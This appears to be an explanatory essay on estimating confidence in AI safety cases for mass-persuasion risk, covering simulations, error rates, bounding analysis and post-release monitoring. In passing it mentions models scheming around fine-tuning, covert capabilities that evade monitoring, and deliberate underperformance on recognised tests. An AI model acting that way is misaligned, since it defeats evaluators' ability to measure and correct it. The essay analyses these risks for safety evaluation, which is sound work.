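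The campaign claim depended on five supporting claims about the program, people's behaviour, the network, the campaigners' tactics and the remaining error. If the developer is 99% confident in four of them but only 80% confident that real people behave at about the simulated rates, multiplying the five confidences gives 77%. Complete confidence in the first four would raise this only to 80%.

#### Estimating the doubts with an LLM

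These calculations need a probability for each doubt, and experts often disagree or can't explain their figures. Barrett and colleagues tried using LLMs as the panel of experts in a version of the Delphi method, where panellists make estimates over several rounds and see each other's reasoning. The LLM panel assessed eight defeaters of the cyber argument. It rated seven as likely to hold, with probabilities from 62% to 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

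Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, and the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points. They present this consistency as a benefit, and it does make the figures reproducible. But ten runs of one procedure can agree and still be wrong, just as a million runs of one simulation can. Stronger evidence is that the procedure was better calibrated than predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of questions. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, but doubts about a safety case often have no answers that can be checked.

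Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it improves the safety case. This seems especially true of a spread estimate. A developer who has to assign a probability that the simulated sharing rate is about right will soon notice that nobody has measured its accuracy.

### Grades in words

Current practice is mostly to describe levels of confidence in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a detailed example, grades its claims about misalignment with phrases such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Persuasion is not one of the report's three main subjects, which are misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

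The grades are part of an explicit model of misalignment risk. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divides this risk into several types of misalignment. The risk from each type is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. A developer could divide persuasion risk in the same way and use a spread estimate to help estimate the harm.

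Probabilities expressed in words are hard to multiply. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 30%, a chain of three unlikely events has a probability of 0.1% for the first reader and 2.7% for the second. But a figure like 0.1% can suggest a precision that nobody has, and words avoid that problem.

Many of the claims also depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act undetected by Anthropic's monitoring. If the first claim is false, Anthropic's failure to observe serious misalignment is much weaker evidence, and several claims lose support together. A reader who counts the claims will therefore overestimate how much independent support the conclusion has.

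Anthropic allowed for errors in its own reasoning. It argued that the risk through the pathways it analysed was "very low", but chose the grade "low" because its uncertainty had increased. It later attributed this uncertainty to recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests. This applies the model-error formula qualitatively, since the chance that the argument is wrong raises the risk above the argument's own estimate. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that there was enough model uncertainty to justify "low" even for someone who accepted most of the claims. He also pointed out that Anthropic had graded one part of the total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could not have been lower.

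Outside reviewers have challenged such grades. The independent evaluator METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

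The value of a review depends on what the reviewers can see. For the August review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't easily discover that the underlying data are wrong. Someone reviewing a spread estimate would need the code, the prompts and the results of every run, and would need to be able to rerun the simulation with different sharing rates.

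## Are simulations better at ruling a risk in than ruling it out?

Simulations are not inherently better at ruling a risk in than at ruling it out. Ruling a risk in means giving sufficient reason to treat it as present, and ruling it out means giving sufficient reason to treat it as absent or acceptably small. Which one a simulation does better depends on how often it misses real risks and how often it raises false alarms, and nobody has measured either rate for simulations of spread. In practice, an alarm is still easier to use than an all-clear, because a developer can trace it to particular simulated events and check them, and because more testing, the usual response to an alarm, requires less evidence than a release does.

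### The argument for an asymmetry

One example of how a harm could happen is enough to show that the risk exists, but ruling the risk out requires showing that the harm can't happen in any way. In the hypothetical safety case, a critic could refute the campaign claim with a single campaign that changes 1,000 additional minds. The developer has to cover every platform, country, topic and tactic, including tactics nobody has thought of yet. Google DeepMind wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it would keep evaluating additional paths to harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, acknowledging that its list was incomplete.

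Researchers who test AI models have made this argument for years. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but if it fails, the testers may have used poor prompts or given up too early. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, also distinguishes between confirming a capability and proving its absence.

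Barnett and Thiergart advised against relying on evaluations as the main way to ensure safety. They listed assumptions behind a reassuring result, such as thorough threat modelling and good elicitation (getting a model's best performance), and argued that developers could not yet justify many of them. They wrote that if regulators do rely on evaluations, developers should have to stop if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if they can't justify the assumptions.

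Another reason to distrust a low score is that the model may have recognised the test and held back. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a heading for this possibility, "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its weapons chapter but not in its manipulation chapter. If a model held back in a persuasion trial, the simulation would use a persuasion rate that was too low, and the error would affect every later step.

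The argument works for capability tests because a model that passes has actually completed the task. A simulated campaign that changes the minds of 5,000 simulated people hasn't persuaded any real ones. It shows that the outcome can happen in the simulation, which gives a lower bound on what simulated people will do.

### Why the cause of a simulated outcome matters

Whether the same outcome could happen in a society depends on why it happened in the simulation. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) distinguish a simulation's ability to produce a pattern from how plausibly it does so. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can simulate a person's skill at multiplication even though most people don't multiply that way. Studying the sticks wouldn't show which multiplications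 people find hard.

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale with four levels and illustrate it with a hypothetical simulation of polarisation on social media.

| Level | What the modeller adds | In the polarisation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | LLM agents post and reply, and the researchers watch |
| 1 | A defined pattern to reproduce | Sentiment scores cluster over time, and human judges find the posts believable |
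| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, with a map from parts of the simulation to parts of the world | Agents engage with posts they agree with, and the feed promotes popular posts |
| 3 | Evidence for or against the hypothesis | Survey data set the starting views, the feed copies a real platform's, and weakening its amplification reduces polarisation, as in earlier studies |

At level 1, the polarisation could come from the prompts, the network, the feed or a combination of these. A researcher could have worded the prompts to produce it. Such a simulation might raise an alarm about spread only because LLMs are agreeable, in which case the result would be evidence about chatbots rather than people.

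On this scale, the simulator that Olejnik and colleagues built is probably at about level 2 for changes of belief. Its formula specifies how an exposure changes a belief, but they have not calibrated the formula against human data. Even reaching level 3 would not show that the simulator has enough evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues note that adding some evidence is easy and that the scale doesn't determine how much is enough. They also warn against using evidence about single agents, such as a good memory for facts, to support a claim about the population.

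A simulation can predict well without copying the real cause. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which helps forecast the weather but doesn't produce it. If a level 1 simulation had correctly flagged the dangerous campaigns of the past ten years, a developer would be right to take its next warning seriously. But Zhao and colleagues argue that such predictions are usually appropriate only as far as researchers can check them against observed outcomes, and that simulating a novel intervention requires plausible mechanisms. Releasing a more persuasive model and adding a new safeguard are both novel interventions.

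An implausible mechanism undermines evidence against a risk as much as evidence for it. If simulated people ignore a campaign because their LLM has been trained to resist manipulation, the developer has learned nothing about how the public would respond.

One advantage of the alarm is that the developer can trace the path that led to it, if the simulation keeps good records of which accounts posted, who saw the posts, who changed their mind and who passed the message on. Each step suggests a check. If the campaign spread because 300 simulated people forwarded a post to relatives, a trial can measure how often real people forward such posts. If they rarely do, the developer can discard that path, and if they often do, the alarm now rests partly on human data.

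When a simulation produces no large cascade, the developer has no such path to examine. The developer can't tell whether the campaign was weak or the simulation lacked the route that a real campaign would have taken, because checking the simulated steps one by one can't reveal a missing step.

### How error rates change the result

Suppose 10 of every 100 new models would let a campaign exceed the limit of 1,000 additional minds. The table compares two hypothetical simulations. Simulation A flags 60% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones, while simulation B flags 90% and clears 60%.

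| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Safe models flagged by mistake | 9 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 6/15 = 40% | 9/45 = 20% |
| Chance of danger after an all-clear | 4/85 = 4.7% | 1/55 = 1.8% |

If the chance of danger is 10% before any simulation, an alarm from simulation A raises it to 40%, while an all-clear lowers it only to about 5%. Simulation B is worse at ruling danger in but better at ruling it out. Its alarm raises the chance only to 20%, because four out of five of its alarms are false, but its all-clear lowers it to less than 2%.

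The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Simulation A's alarm multiplies them by 6 (0.6/0.1), and its all-clear divides them by 2.25 (0.9/0.4). For Simulation B the factors are swapped, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 2.25 and its all-clear divides them by 6. Nothing about simulation as a method makes a simulation like A more likely than one like B.

A developer can also move a simulation from one type towards the other by changing the threshold for flagging a model. If the simulation flags a model once it persuades 300 simulated people instead of 1,000, it will catch more dangerous models but also flag more safe ones. A report that a model "passed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the developer set the threshold and why.

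The rule that one path is enough has a similar effect. Suppose a developer simulates 20 kinds of campaign and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds the limit. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each one by chance, and these failures are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Even if the search catches 95% of dangerous models, an alarm raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 14%, while an all-clear lowers it to 1.5%. As the developer searches more paths, finding a bad one becomes weaker evidence of danger and finding none becomes stronger evidence of safety, provided that the search covers the paths that matter.

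The original argument still holds because of that proviso. Every path missing from the simulation adds to the share of dangerous models it fails to catch, and more runs will not reduce that share. The possibility that the whole simulation model is wrong, which the model-error formula accounts for, has the same effect.

Ruling a risk out also tends to require more extreme probabilities. To lower the chance of danger from 10% to one in 1,000, a simulation that clears 90% of safe models would have to miss no more than about 0.8% of dangerous ones. By the standard calculation for a run of successes, a developer could be 95% confident of that miss rate only if the simulation caught all of about 370 dangerous campaigns. Nobody has data on anywhere near that many. Raising the chance of danger to 20% may justify another test, and simulation B is enough to do that.

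### Ruling a risk out with pessimistic numbers

A bounding analysis uses pessimistic values throughout, so the true outcome should be no worse than the result. It offers the best chance of ruling a risk out because it doesn't have to predict the outcome accurately. British nuclear operators use it when they can't do a realistic analysis with confidence. The example below applies the idea to persuasion by analogy and doesn't come from any developer's practice.

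Suppose the developer first releases the new model to only 5,000 people. The claim is that their conversations with it will change fewer than 1,000 additional minds during the trial period, including those of people they talk to afterwards.

| Input | Best estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have a persuasive conversation with the model | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them it convinces during the period | 6% | 10% |
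| Others whom each convinced person goes on to convince, on average | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Minds changed in total | about 67 | about 833 |

With the pessimistic values, the model convinces 500 users directly, and the chain formula multiplies that by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The result is still below 1,000, even though the calculation assumes that today's public models would have convinced none of these people.

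Raising any input raises the total, so the true figure can exceed 833 only if at least one input is worse than its pessimistic value. The number of users can't be worse, which leaves two inputs. If each has a 5% chance of being worse, the bound has at most a 10% chance of failing, regardless of how the two are related. A reviewer can argue about those two inputs without understanding a simulator.

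Calculating the bound takes only arithmetic, but a simulation can help test it. The developer can run thousands of varied scenarios that stay within the three pessimistic values and look for any that averages more than 833 changed minds. If one does, the calculation has left something out.

Simulated scenarios can't expose a pathway that the simulation also omits. The example counts what happens after conversations, but one of the 5,000 users could paste the model's text into posts that a million people read. If the posts convince one reader in 200, they change 5,000 minds, and the bound of 833 doesn't cover them. The developer would have to block that use or calculate a separate bound for it.

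A bound also needs a limit to compare it with, and nobody has agreed on one. The limit of 1,000 is invented, and the same release would fail a limit of 500. Google's manipulation threshold refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number. If a developer chose the limit after calculating 833, the comparison would not test the release, because the developer could pick a limit that the release passes.

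At full scale, the bounds are too wide to be useful. With ten million users, the same pessimistic values give about 1.7 million changed minds. Even if the model convinced only one user in 5,000 and nobody passed anything on, the total would be 2,000. Every model that can hold a conversation would fail, including those already on the market, so the result would not show whether the new one is worse. Social media campaigns have the same problem. If the model convinces 8% of the people a message reaches and 25% of those share it with 50 others, R is exactly 1 and the formula gives no finite bound.

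The pessimistic value is not always obvious, either. A campaign with more active accounts reaches more people, but a platform may also notice it sooner, so a medium-sized campaign could do more harm than a large one. An average can mislead in the same way, as the earlier example of uneven populations showed.

Bounding therefore suits small, staged releases in which the developer can enforce limits on the number of users and on what they do with the output. Measurements from each stage could also narrow the bounds for the next.

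### Acting on weak evidence

How strong the evidence is and what the developer should do about it are separate questions. If a simulation indicates a risk, that can justify a further test even when the result is probably wrong, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. The developer may need stronger evidence to justify a release than a simulation result that finds no risk and is probably right.

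Anthropic made a decision of this kind about biological weapons. As its models scored higher on evaluations, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It described its response as precautionary, and it did not have to show that the model would give such help before acting.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as highly uncertain, but uses them to decide which scenarios to study first. Estimates of how far a persuasion campaign would spread could be used the same way. If the estimate is higher for a campaign in private messaging groups than for one on public feeds, testers can start with the private groups, and if that ranking is wrong, they lose some time.

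The "cannot rule out" rule is harder to apply to persuasion than to biological weapons. A developer can block detailed help with biological weapons and affect few legitimate users, whereas a request for a persuasive paragraph about immigration may come from a propagandist, a candidate or a student preparing for a debate. Trials have also shown that current models change people's minds. If a developer had to act whenever it couldn't rule out large-scale harm, it would probably have to act on every capable model, so the rule would no longer distinguish between them. For persuasion, the rule needs a comparison, such as whether the developer can rule out that the new model is substantially more dangerous than the public ones.

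Whether to run a further trial with people can depend on the type of simulation. Suppose, as a rough example, that the trial costs $2 million, including the delay, and reliably identifies a dangerous model, and that releasing a dangerous model does $100 million of harm. The trial is then worth running if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%.

With simulation A, the developer should run the trial after either an alarm (40%) or an all-clear (4.7%), so the simulation doesn't affect the decision. With simulation B, the developer should run the trial after an alarm (20%) but could narrowly justify skipping it after an all-clear (1.8%). Only simulation B, which has the weaker alarm, could therefore save the developer money. But nobody should skip a trial on that basis today, because a gap of 0.2 percentage points is meaningless when the error rates behind it are guesses.

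### What false alarms cost

The value of precaution depends on what it costs as well as the dangers it catches. In the example, a developer who runs a trial after every alarm, and at no other time, would run 15 trials per 100 models with simulation A and 45 with simulation B. The 30 extra trials cost $60 million and catch three more dangerous models, at $20 million per model. Each of those models would have done $100 million worth of harm, so the extra trials are worth the money. They would not be if each trial cost more than $10 million.

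That calculation assumes that a false alarm leads only to a trial. Restricting the model instead would hurt users who want help with persuasion for honest reasons. A filter that stops manipulative campaigns will stop some run by charities, health agencies and candidates with little money. A trial can also harm people, because researchers have to expose participants to attempts at manipulation.

False alarms also affect how people respond to later alarms. A safety team using simulation B would find that 36 of the first 45 alarms were false, and might reasonably start checking new ones less carefully. Managers whose projects are delayed would have a reason to raise the alarm threshold or adjust the simulated people until the alarms stop. Simulation B would then miss more dangers, much as simulation A does, without anyone having openly decided to accept that.

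A developer can limit these costs by responding in stages. When a simulation shows a path to harm, the developer could first check the path for implausible steps, which might take a few days, then test the doubtful steps with human participants, and restrict the model only if the danger still seems real after both checks. This order makes sense only before release. Once a model is in use, harm can accumulate while the checks continue, so a temporary restriction may be the better first step.

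### Testing an all-clear after release

Observations after release can show that an all-clear was wrong. METR (2025) published a safety framework that any company may copy, with sections on monitoring after release and updating the model's safety report. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also has a section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement. To test a spread estimate, a developer would also have to state in advance which observations would contradict it.

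The prediction has to be about something observable. Nobody can count the 200 additional changed minds in the hypothetical estimate, but the same simulation also predicts how widely posts spread. At the assumed sharing rate of 18%, each starting account in the new model's campaign leads to an average of about 2.2 sharers, including itself. If the true rate is 28%, which is high enough to push the increase past 1,000 changed minds, the average is about 6.3.

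The developer could therefore record a prediction before release that campaigns will average about two sharers per starting account, and commit to reopening the safety case if any detected campaign averages more than four. An average of four corresponds to a sharing rate of 25% and about 530 additional minds changed, so a campaign would pass this threshold before it reached the limit. In a campaign with 100 starting accounts, chance alone would typically shift the average by only about 0.2 if the chains are independent.

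Without such a commitment, a developer can explain away almost any result. If a campaign spreads three times as far as expected, the developer can call it an unusual case and add a rule to the simulation to account for it.

Other triggers could concern the assumptions behind the estimate:

- Many more people use the model than the safety case assumed.
- A price cut makes large campaigns much cheaper.
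- A platform changes its feed in a way that gives unknown accounts more reach.
- A new human trial finds a higher persuasion rate or longer-lasting effects.

A correct prediction about sharing would still leave the claim about beliefs untested. Repeated surveys of the same people could help test it, but the effect of one AI model would be hard to separate from everything else that influenced them.

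### What reports of influence operations can detect

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on influence operations they have caught using their models. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of AI-assisted campaigns, so they are an obvious source for checking a simulation result that rules out persuasion risk.

An AI company can see its customers' accounts, prompts and outputs. It may notice one customer generating hundreds of comments in the voices of different people, or several accounts giving the model the same instructions. It usually can't see who reads the comments after the customer posts them elsewhere. A social media platform can see the posts and their audience, but often not which model wrote them. Neither can see whether readers changed their minds. An operation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI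 company.

The reports also cover only the operations that investigators found, which may differ from the ones that matter most. A careless operation is easier to catch and probably less effective, so a series of reports about campaigns with tiny audiences is weak evidence that all campaigns fail. A rise in the number of reports could reflect either more campaigns or more investigators.

Evidence from these real campaigns is still better at ruling the risk in than ruling it out. One well-documented operation that used the model and persuaded thousands of people would refute the developer's claim. If no such operation has been reported, that supports the claim only to the extent that the investigators would have found one.

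The developer can estimate how much support that is. Suppose simulation A has given an all-clear, which puts the chance of danger at 4.7%, and monitoring then finds no harmful campaign for a year. The chance of danger falls only to 3.3% if monitoring had a 30% chance of catching such a campaign, but to about 0.25% if it had a 95% chance. The developer can partly measure this detection rate now, unlike the simulation's error rates. Testers can run mock campaigns through ordinary customer accounts, without publishing any of the output, and count how many the monitoring team finds.
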